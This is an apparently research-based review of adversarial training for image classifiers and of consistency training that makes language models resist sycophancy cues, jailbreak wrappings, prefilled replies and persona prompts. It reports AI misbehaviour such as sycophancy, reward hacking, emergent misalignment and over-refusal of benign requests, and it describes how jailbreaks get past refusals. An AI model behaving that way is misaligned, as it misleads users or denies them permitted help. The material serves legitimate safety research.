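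α L(f(x′), y) + β L(f_c(x), y) + γ D(h(z′), constant z_c)

where f_c and z_c are the outputs and features that the network computes with its clean normalisation layers. In SimSiam the predictor prevents collapse. Here the labels already do that, and Waseda and colleagues use it as a stabiliser, because the perturbed features change with every new attack. With the other two changes in place, the predictor raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 51.46% to 52.40%. It raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to either 86.29% or 87.23%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Without separate normalisation or without the stop-gradient, it brought little or nothing.

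The method also matches features at several points in the last stage of the network. It sets α, the weight on the perturbed images, to the clean training accuracy of the previous epoch, and β, the weight on the clean images, to 1 − α. At 90% clean accuracy, the perturbed images get nine times the weight of the clean ones.

The results for CIFAR-10 are:

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
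|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 86.06% | 46.26% |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% | 48.85% | 88.19% | 52.56% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% | 90.89% | 50.77% |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44% | 50.28% | 90.06% | 54.03% |

AR-AT's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy. With the WideResNet, it is less robust than both TRADES and LBGAT unless the developer also averages the weights, which could have helped the other methods too. The fairer comparison is a WideResNet trained with AR-AT at 9/255 instead of 8/255. Without averaging, it reached 89.83% clean and 52.60% robust accuracy, compared with 88.28% and 52.49% for LBGAT. AR-AT took 15% longer to train than plain adversarial training, while TRADES and LBGAT took about 50% longer.

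The same changes work on TRADES, which compares outputs instead of features. Waseda and colleagues built a version of it with a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and an added classification loss on the perturbed image.

| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified, without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
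| Modified, without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The modified version of TRADES has 4.4 points higher clean accuracy than the original and is no less robust. But removing separate normalisation from it raises robust accuracy by 1.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points, so for this loss, separate normalisation partly trades robustness for clean accuracy.

### A new explanation for clean teachers

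Modified TRADES performs about as well as LBGAT, which in this comparison reached 85.50% clean and 49.26% robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues conclude that methods with a separate clean teacher, such as LBGAT and ARREST, succeed at least partly because they process clean and perturbed inputs in separate networks. The teacher has its own normalisation statistics, and the consistency loss cannot pull the student's clean features towards perturbed ones through the target. In LBGAT the consistency loss trains both networks, but its gradient through the clean outputs updates only the teacher's weights.

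To test this, they varied how many layers the clean and perturbed passes shared. High robustness was hard to reach with the plain loss, or with AR-AT with shared normalisation, when the passes shared all their weights. Both did better with separate networks. The full AR-AT improved when the passes shared layers. This may also explain why Cui and colleagues lost accuracy when LBGAT's teacher and student shared most of their weights.

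Another test complicates the idea that AR-AT needs no teacher. Waseda and colleagues took one trained ResNet-18 and switched only its normalisation layers:

| Normalisation layers in use | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Those for perturbed images | 87.93% | 52.13% |
| Those for clean images | 92.84% | 1.98% |

With the clean layers, the network is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one but has almost no robustness. The consistency targets come from this version, so AR-AT in effect contains its own non-robust clean teacher, which shares most of the student's weights.

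### Invariant features that separate classes poorly

The plain loss succeeded in making the features of clean and perturbed images similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.9985, the highest of all the methods compared, against 0.9693 for TRADES and 0.9450 for AR-AT. But clean accuracy was almost five points lower than with AR-AT, and the classes were less clearly separated in a two-dimensional plot of the features of 2,000 test images.

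Clean and perturbed images can have highly similar features simply because all images do, even those of different classes. If a typical cat has the features (10, 1) and a typical dog has (10, 2), their cosine similarity is 0.995. A similarity of 0.9985 between clean and perturbed images is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the similarity between classes.

For the same reason, the claim that AR-AT combines high invariance with high accuracy warrants caution. Its similarity of 0.9450 is barely above the 0.9423 of plain adversarial training, which has no consistency loss. So small a difference would make sense if AR-AT works mostly by supplying better targets, because it matches features across two sets of normalisation layers and never requires clean and perturbed images to have the same features under one set.

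### How far the evidence for AR-AT reaches

The main experiments use the small CIFAR images. The largest images, at 160 × 160 pixels, come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On Imagenette, AR-AT reached 88.66% clean and 59.28% robust accuracy, compared with 79.21% and 53.98% for TRADES. Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, so these results do not show how the methods perform on the full ImageNet.

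Separate normalisation also assumes that the network uses batch normalisation. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image encoders, use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each input. Clean and perturbed inputs therefore cannot distort each other's statistics, so separate normalisation may be unnecessary. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether something similar would help in transformers, and they have no rule for choosing which layers to match in a new architecture.

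No independent group appears to have published a replication of AR-AT's results. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) counts AR-AT among the leading methods, but its description restates the original claim. The baselines can be partly checked against other published results. Waseda and colleagues' rerun of LBGAT came close to its published accuracy, but their ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reached only 42.42% under AutoAttack, while another group's ResNet-18 reached 46.74%. AR-AT's lead in robustness over plain adversarial training is therefore probably closer to two percentage points than seven.

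### Margins larger than necessary

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy by pushing the decision boundary too far from some images. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training increases this distance, called the margin, more than necessary along certain adversarial directions.

A line of images might start with a clean cat at position 0 and gradually turn into a dog. To resist perturbations of up to 8, the model's decision boundary must lie beyond 8. If training pushes it to 20, the model labels a real dog at position 15 a cat, and the extra distance brings no benefit under an attack limited to 8.

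Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. In the picture above, a helper example might be the cat image altered as far as position 16 and labelled "dog". This example pulls the boundary back to between 8 and 16, where the cat image is still robust to perturbation and the model classifies more dogs correctly.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, also attribute part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to a large and unnecessary increase in margin. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, note that common remedies for robust overfitting lower clean accuracy further. They report that adding helper examples to these remedies recovers some of the lost accuracy without reducing robust accuracy.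 Their result supports a technique related to HAT but does not replicate HAT itself.

An experiment in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) shows how much unnecessary margin can reduce clean accuracy. ReBAT, a recent method for reducing robust overfitting, can optionally train with larger perturbations, for example up to 10/255, after the learning rate first drops. Doing so on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

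### Weaker attacks near the boundary

Researchers disagree about how to treat training images that the model classifies correctly but only just. Some give these boundary images more weight because they are the most vulnerable. Others weaken their perturbations or soften their targets, because a full-strength attack may leave nothing that the model can learn from. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, collected results for both approaches with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

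| Method | Treatment of boundary images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | more weight | 58.43% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | more weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
| MMA | perturbations adapted to each image | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | helper examples | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| TE | targets averaged over past predictions | 56.45% | 26.30% |

The numbers come from different papers, so they are only roughly comparable, but neither side is clearly ahead.

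Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of boundary images by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, using misclassified images only in their clean form. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary image if an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual bound, could change the network's prediction. Reducing the perturbations of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero barely affected the network's final robustness, and moderate perturbations improved its clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other correctly classified images severely reduced robustness.

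The size of the groups may explain much of the result that Wang and colleagues call surprising. In their later tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 82.92% accuracy on clean images to 51.81% under a ten-step attack at 8/255, a loss of 31 points. If that loss were proportional to the size of the attack, an attack of 0.8/255 would make the model misclassify only about three more images in a hundred. Weakening the perturbations for such a small group could hardly change robustness much. A fairer test would weaken them for an equally small random sample of the other images.

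### Letting features change

From this experiment, Wang and colleagues conclude that robust training should keep the label fixed but let the features respond to a perturbation. Their formal target, robust alignment, requires every layer h to satisfy

h(x + μδ) − h(x) = μ · [ h(x + δ) − h(x) ] for every μ between 0 and 1

The condition requires features to change linearly as the perturbation grows. If a feature is 2 on the clean image and 4 on the perturbed one, half the perturbation should give 3. A network whose features stay constant throughout the perturbation set also satisfies the condition, as does a collapsed network, which gives every image the same features. Training therefore needs the labels to rule out useless solutions.

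In training, Wang and colleagues approximate this target with a consistency loss on mixed images. They make two random augmentations x₁ and x₂ of an image, attack each to get x₁′ and x₂′, and draw a random mixing weight b between 0 and 1. The loss is

JS( f(b x₁′ + (1 − b) x₂′), b f(x₁) + (1 − b) f(x₂) )

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With b = 0.5, if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on x₁ and 0.7 on x₂, the target for the mixture of the attacked images is 0.8.

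The complete method, RAAT, treats each training image as follows:

1. Attack the image with a bound of 0.8/255.
2. If the model is wrong on the result, train on this weakly perturbed image with the true label. Otherwise attack at 8/255 and train on that version.
3. If the model classifies the clean image correctly, add the consistency loss with a weight of 1.

Unlike TRADES, the third step never makes a wrong prediction more stable. As written, the second step also exempts images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and these probably far outnumber the boundary images.

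The loss does not closely match its stated aim. At b = 1, it compares f(x₁′) with f(x₁), which makes it an ordinary consistency loss that penalises any change in the output. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss penalises curvature but not slope, which would allow the output to change steadily, but their proof takes the limit as the attack size goes to zero. A second theorem shows that consistency can close the gap between clean and robust generalisation in a simple artificial task, given enough extra unlabelled data. RAAT instead uses augmented copies of the labelled images, which contain less new information than extra unlabelled data would.

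The gains are modest. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92%, 46.74% | 87.49%, 50.96% | 56.56%, 25.02% |
| TRADES | 79.67%, 47.62% | 85.35%, 51.88% | 55.39%, 24.51% |
| Tack and colleagues' loss | 83.42%, 47.72% | 86.90%, 50.83% | 58.53%, 25.39% |
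| RAAT | 83.69%, 47.94% | 87.54%, 51.76% | 58.53%, 25.65% |

RAAT improved on plain adversarial training in every column, but with a ResNet-18 it beat Tack and colleagues' consistency loss between two attacked views by at most 0.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs. The better evidence is that adding RAAT to ReBAT's code raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Wang and colleagues report that weakening the perturbations and adding the consistency loss each improved both clean and AutoAttack accuracy. There appears to be no independent replication of RAAT.

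### How much of the loss remains

*PRBench* reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 94.85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each repair recovers less than half of the accuracy lost relative to that figure.

| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Shortfall against ordinary training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES to modified TRADES | 81.25% → 85.62% | 13.6 → 9.2 points | 48.54% → 48.58% |
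| Adversarial training to AR-AT | 83.77% → 87.82% | 11.1 → 7.0 points | 42.42% → 49.02% |
| Adversarial training to RAAT | 82.92% → 83.69% | 11.9 → 11.2 points | 46.74% → 47.94% |

Changing the gradient flow and the normalisation recovers about a third of the lost clean accuracy, and RAAT recovers about a fifteenth. With a WideResNet, AR-AT comes within five points of ordinary training. HAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 2.6 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' plain adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower. The two results also come from different setups, so HAT's effect is harder to judge.

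After these repairs, attacks still succeed on about half of the test images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a much larger network on far more data, and it did considerably better on both clean and attacked images.

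## Consistency between clean and altered prompts in language models

A language model may answer a question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user says they prefer it. The question alone is the clean prompt, and the question with the added cue is the wrapped prompt. Text has no natural counterpart to the 8/255 bound on pixel changes in images, so the perturbation set consists of whatever cues the developer writes or generates.

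Earlier consistency losses for language models did not change the wording of the input. SMART (2019) searches for small changes to the input word embeddings and penalises the resulting change in the output, much like virtual adversarial training. R-Drop (2021) processes each input twice with different dropout masks and penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs in both directions.

Newer methods change the wording of the prompt. A frozen copy of the model (the teacher) processes the clean prompt to produce a target, and the model being trained (the student) learns to match that target when given a wrapped version of the same prompt. The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student, because its only advantage is an easier prompt.

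*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text, such as a role-playing scenario, to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. In both cases the model often responds well to the clean prompt, so that response can serve as the training target and the developer doesn't have to write one. These targets also stay up to date, whereas a fixed set of example responses becomes outdated when the developer changes the model's guidelines or builds a better model.

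### Matching responses and matching activations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on these probabilities:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its response y.
2. Pair that response with the wrapped prompt.
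3. Fine-tune the model to produce y after the wrapped prompt, by minimising −Σ log p_θ(y_t | wrapped prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1}) over the tokens of y.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the saved response as the label. Each target is a single sampled token, but the loss averaged over many samples has the same gradient as KL(target, output).

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares internal states instead. At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. With h for the residual stream and θ₀ for the weights before training, the loss is

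average over layers l and positions t of ‖h_θ,l,t(wrapped) − h_θ₀,l,t(clean)‖²

ACT treats the clean states as constants and computes its loss only on the prompts, so it needs no responses. It applies the loss only to the ending that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. If the cue comes before the question, the shared ending is the whole question, but if a jailbreak adds text at the end, it is little more than the end-of-prompt marker.

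Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean prompt's internal states into the model while it processed the wrapped prompt. When they copied the states at every layer, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer in 86% of cases, compared with 65% when they copied a single layer and 49% normally. Training with ACT raised the figure only to 64%. Copying made the states identical across the whole prompt, but ACT trains on only part of the prompt and can't be expected to do the same.

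### Sycophancy in ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. They compared BCT and ACT with two other methods:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the clean prompt's response relative to that of the wrapped prompt's response.
- Fine-tuning on old data uses responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model.

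The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, with its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Old data | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.8% (52.8%) | 72.0% (60.9%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 70.3% (77.3%) | 71.9% (77.2%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
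| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 64.0% (65.3%) | 66.1% (65.3%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 73.0% (79.7%) | 72.5% (82.9%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 81.4% (66.4%) | 73.0% (89.6%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

On the last three Gemma models, BCT and ACT both improved resistance to sycophancy by about 10 to 12 points without reducing accuracy. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well, but this is less true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model. BCT improved its resistance by 3.2 points. ACT improved it by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. Training on the old responses reduced Gemini's accuracy by almost 24 points, which supports using the model's own responses instead.

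BCT and ACT seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the internal states for clean and wrapped prompts, and ACT hardly reduced the loss on responses.

### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several ways and kept only the examples where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Every training target is therefore a refusal, and the data contain no harmless requests, so training could cause over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests.

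The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two sets of wrapped harmful requests and two sets of benign ones. The old data for this experiment came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | Attack success | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| BCT and ACT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| Old data | 12.6% | 85.1% |

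BCT stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but the share of benign requests that the model refused rose from 6% to almost 25%. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because the benign requests in this test were chosen to look harmful. The refusal figure is also imprecise, because the two benign sets contain only 191 requests and the judge was another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a deliberately difficult sample, the researchers agreed with 79% of the judge's verdicts on benign requests.

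Some of the over-refusal comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose among training runs, since other settings led to fewer refusals but somewhat less safety. Developers usually also train models to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues left this out to compare the methods in isolation, but they expect it would help.

Training on old data worked better for jailbreaks than for sycophancy. The resulting model let through seven points more attacks than the BCT model but answered almost ten points more benign requests, so it is unclear whether fresh responses are better for jailbreaks. BCT may also have reduced Gemini's general ability. Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT on jailbreaks, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiments, but these scores are comparable only if both experiments used the same version of the test.

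ACT was more useful on some smaller models. On Gemma 2 27B, it reduced average attack success from 57.9% to 19.1%, while the share of benign requests answered rose slightly. The reduction was smaller on Gemma 3 27B, from 66.0% to 47.5%.

### Matching attention and MLP states

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Gautam and colleagues (2026) introduced a loss for each:

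- **Attention consistency training** penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights for the clean and the wrapped prompt.
- **MLP consistency training** penalises the cosine distance between the activations inside the MLP. Training leaves the MLP's own weights alone and changes only the attention weights, so the model has to learn to send the MLP the same information despite the cue.

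The paper measures sycophancy as the increase in how often a model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue is added to the prompt. If the model picks that answer in 10% of cases without the cue and 40% with it, the effect of the cue is 30 percentage points. The next table shows how much of this effect remained after training on sycophancy, and how many harmful requests from the ClearHarm collection succeeded after training on jailbreaks. Both columns are averages over five models. The table omits the jailbreak figure for ACT because the paper contradicts itself on whether ACT was tested on jailbreaks.

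| What the loss matches | Remaining effect of the cue | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 100% | 35% |
| Responses (BCT) | 78% | 36% |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4% | – |
| MLP activations | 19% | 37% |
| Attention weights | 2% | 27% |

Matching internal states almost eliminated this form of sycophancy. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, it only reduced the rate from 90% to between 80% and 84%. A rate of 50% would mean no sycophancy.

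Gautam and colleagues' weak results for BCT conflict with the earlier results of Irpan and colleagues. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues used BCT to reduce attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while Gautam and colleagues measured 49% before training and 51% after. The two groups used different wrappings. They also trained differently: Gautam and colleagues used a fixed 500 steps, whereas Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method. BCT may have had too little training in the later study.

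Attention matching lowered attack success on average but raised it on Qwen3-4B, which refused almost everything to begin with. The rate on that model rose from 6% to 27%. On the two Gemma models, it fell by about half, from 51% to 23% and from 49% to 24%.

### Where matching internal states makes behaviour worse

Some failures develop over a conversation. When a user rejects every answer, Gemma models begin to write replies that resemble expressions of distress. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject 20 answers in a row from Gemma 3 27B, and another model scored the replies for signs of frustration. The table shows the share of final replies that scored at least 5 out of 10.

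| Training | Open-ended requests | Maths puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACT | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| Attention matching | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| MLP matching | 88.8% | 94.7% |

All three internal losses made the replies worse on open-ended requests. They also raised the average score over the puzzle conversations, from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1, even though ACT's final replies were slightly better.

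The likely reason is that most of the conversation has no clean counterpart. The clean prompt contains only the original question, while the loss also covers an earlier answer and the user's rejection of it. Many internal states can satisfy such a loss without producing a calm reply. BCT avoids this problem because its target is the reply itself. However, another model rewrote some of these targets to make their tone suitable, an advantage that a pure consistency method would not have.

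Internal losses are also poorly suited to prefilled replies, where an attacker writes the first words of the model's response, because the loss is zero from the start, as explained earlier. BCT instead compares predictions after the attacker's words. It reduced the increase in harmful answers caused by prefilling to zero, from 52 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points on Gemma 3 27B. The training also included some ordinary examples of refusals, which probably contributed. With ACT, the increase on Gemma rose to 80 points. A loss of zero cannot explain that, so something else in the training must have changed the model.

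A third test placed biographical facts about a person before the question, which can lead a model to speak as that person. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, an untrained Gemma model took on the identity in 93% of cases. BCT and MLP matching both reduced this to zero for all 44 people tested, although the training examples covered only one of them. When the facts described harmless people, MLP matching lowered the average safety score of the model's answers from 90 to 60 out of 100, while BCT raised it to 100. But BCT also stopped the model from adopting harmless identities, which could be a disadvantage when a user wants role-play.

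### Transfer between threats

Gautam and colleagues found that consistency training against one threat sometimes helps against others, as it should if it teaches a general habit of ignoring irrelevant context. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreak examples reduced the effect of sycophancy cues to 42% of its original size, and the average frustration score on puzzles from 4.5 to 0.8. Oddly, the same training did not reduce jailbreaks. Ordinary instruction training also lowered the frustration score, to 3.2, so some of the transfer may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

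Other transfers were harmful. MLP matching on sycophancy raised the frustration score to 5.9. BCT on frustration raised the score for the model's answers from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when facts about a harmful person came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the same facts came after. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly, which is wrong when the user's instructions call for resistance.

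Two of the reported transfers are uncertain. The paper's main text says that BCT on frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%, but its appendix gives both numbers as refusal rates, so it is unclear whether the training made the model less safe or safer. The main text also says that training on sycophancy or jailbreaks reduced the effect of prefilling from 52 to 34 points, but 52 appears to be the starting value for Llama. Gemma started at 36, so a drop to 34 would be almost no improvement.

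### Training on the student's own responses

During BCT, the model learns only from good responses that the frozen copy wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words. If the first few words follow the cue, BCT has given it no practice in recovering. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the student write the responses instead:

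1. The student responds to the wrapped prompt.
2. The frozen copy receives the clean prompt followed by the student's response, and computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training lowers the average of log p_θ(y_t | wrapped prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − log p_θ₀(y_t | clean prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1}).
4. The student writes new responses with its updated weights, and the steps repeat.

Suppose the next token can only be "A" or "B". The student assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after the wrapped prompt, and the frozen copy assigns them 0.1 and 0.9 after the clean one. If the student generates "A", the difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08, so training makes "A" less likely. If it generates "B", the difference is −1.50. The average, 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50, is 1.36, which is KL(output, target). BCT uses the opposite order, KL(target, output). On-policy training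 therefore mainly penalises responses that the frozen copy would almost never give, but it requires generating new responses throughout training.

On-policy training reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers across three models from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each finished model, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. Models trained on-policy resisted about 99% of attempts. BCT's result is unclear because the abstract reports a defence rate of 87%, but the introduction reports that the attacker succeeded on 87% of the harmful requests, which would mean a defence rate of 13%.

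The same procedure can teach a model to mention a danger unprompted. The frozen copy receives a relevant safety fact in its prompt, and the student is trained to match the copy's response without having that fact in its own prompt. According to the abstract, on-policy training did better than BCT at this in two of three models and equally well in the third.

Han and colleagues tested general ability with science questions, instruction following and mathematics. They report that BCT caused substantial losses for some models and tasks, including a 28-point drop on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, and that on-policy training largely avoided such losses. Irpan and colleagues found much smaller losses from BCT, but they measured ability with multiple-choice questions and switched off Gemini's step-by-step reasoning. Several of the models Han and colleagues trained had reasoning switched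 on, and fine-tuning on fixed responses may do more harm when reasoning is on.

### Models that already misbehave

On-policy training still depends on a frozen copy that responds well to the clean prompt. Africa and Mani examined what happens when the model already misbehaves. They fine-tuned seven open models to show one of four faults, applied consistency training and measured the fault again:

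- reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad advice;
- reliance on a spurious correlation, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions the ambience;
- sycophancy.

Of the seven methods tested, ACT and BCT compare a clean prompt with a wrapped one, and the other five generate new training responses. Three of these choose or filter responses using the model's confidence, a separate ranking model or agreement between answer formats. In the other two, the model revises or scores its own response.

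The table covers models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common, then the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | ACT | BCT | Other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100%, −55.2 | 95%, −48.5 | 40% to 80%, −27.7 to −1.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95%, −17.2 | 95%, −17.5 | 38% to 76%, −5.3 to +0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 30%, +9.5 | 70%, −13.2 | 28% to 61%, −3.9 to +2.5 |
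| Sycophancy | 10%, +18.8 | 35%, +10.0 | 12% to 42%, −1.7 to +7.8 |

ACT and BCT had much larger effects than the other methods, both good and bad. Each was run 20 times. ACT clearly increased sycophancy. BCT reduced it in seven runs and increased it in most of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

The large reductions in reward hacking may partly reflect a loss of general ability. One of the paper's tables gives average MMLU scores of 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% for the other methods. Some of the reward hacking tests check for a particular string or choice, which a model that could no longer answer sensibly would also fail to produce. The paper's MMLU tables are inconsistent with one another, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

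Model size also affects the results. At 70 billion parameters, the five response-generating methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani did not test ACT or BCT at that size.

### When selection amplifies a fault

Africa and Mani study methods that generate k responses and train on the highest-scoring one. They prove that this selection makes the fault more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. In the first case, a larger k makes the fault more common still.

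For example, suppose half of all responses get a high score, and the fault appears in 60% of high-scoring responses and 40% of low-scoring ones. A random response then has the fault 50% of the time. With three candidates, the chance that at least one has a high score is 87.5%, so the selected response has the fault 57.5% of the time (0.875 × 60% + 0.125 × 40%). As the number of candidates grows, this rate approaches 60%.

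In practice, η was nearly flat for most combinations of fault and method, so selecting among responses should have had little effect. Africa and Mani confirmed this for reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a single unselected response reduced the fault by 15 to 22 points, while training on one chosen from 16 reduced it by only 7 to 10. They conclude that most of the change comes from how the generated responses as a whole differ from the model's usual output.

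Sycophancy may be an exception. Training on one response per prompt, without selection or revision, lowered it by only 0.7 points on average, while four of the five methods increased it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophantic responses follow a rigid pattern of praise and agreement that persists when the prompt changes, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. But only one of the five methods differed significantly from the version without selection.

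The proposition does not apply to ACT and BCT, because neither chooses among candidates. Their effect depends on the response or internal states that the clean prompt produces.

### Why the sycophancy results differ

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually respond well to clean prompts, whereas the sycophantic models often produced faulty targets.

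This is plausible, but their example doesn't fit it well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 without suggesting an answer, so there is nothing for the response to agree with. The response could still be a bad target if the model had learned to write confirmations regardless of the question, or if it got the calculation wrong.

The two groups also used different versions of BCT. Irpan and colleagues trained on complete responses. Africa and Mani's main text describes this usual version, but according to their appendix, they compared next-token probabilities at the positions where the clean and altered prompts overlap. The version in the appendix doesn't train the model on the response, and it has little shared text to compare because their example prompts end in different words. ACT has the same problem with these prompts.

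An experiment by Gautam and colleagues gives better evidence that clean behaviour matters. They fine-tuned three models on harmful data in which every example included an instruction describing the harmful behaviour. The models then behaved well without the instruction, but gave harmful responses in 29% to 40% of cases with it. BCT with no more than 200 of each model's own clean responses reduced this rate to almost zero. Further training on ordinary instructions helped much less. BCT can therefore work on a model that has been trained to misbehave, if the model still responds well to clean prompts.

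A direct test would keep the model and method fixed and vary only how often the clean response is bad. Gautam and colleagues came closest when they repeated the experiment with a filter that removed about a third of the clean responses for low quality, and BCT worked about equally well with and without the filter. But clearly harmful responses were rare even before filtering, so the experiment does not show how many of them BCT can tolerate.
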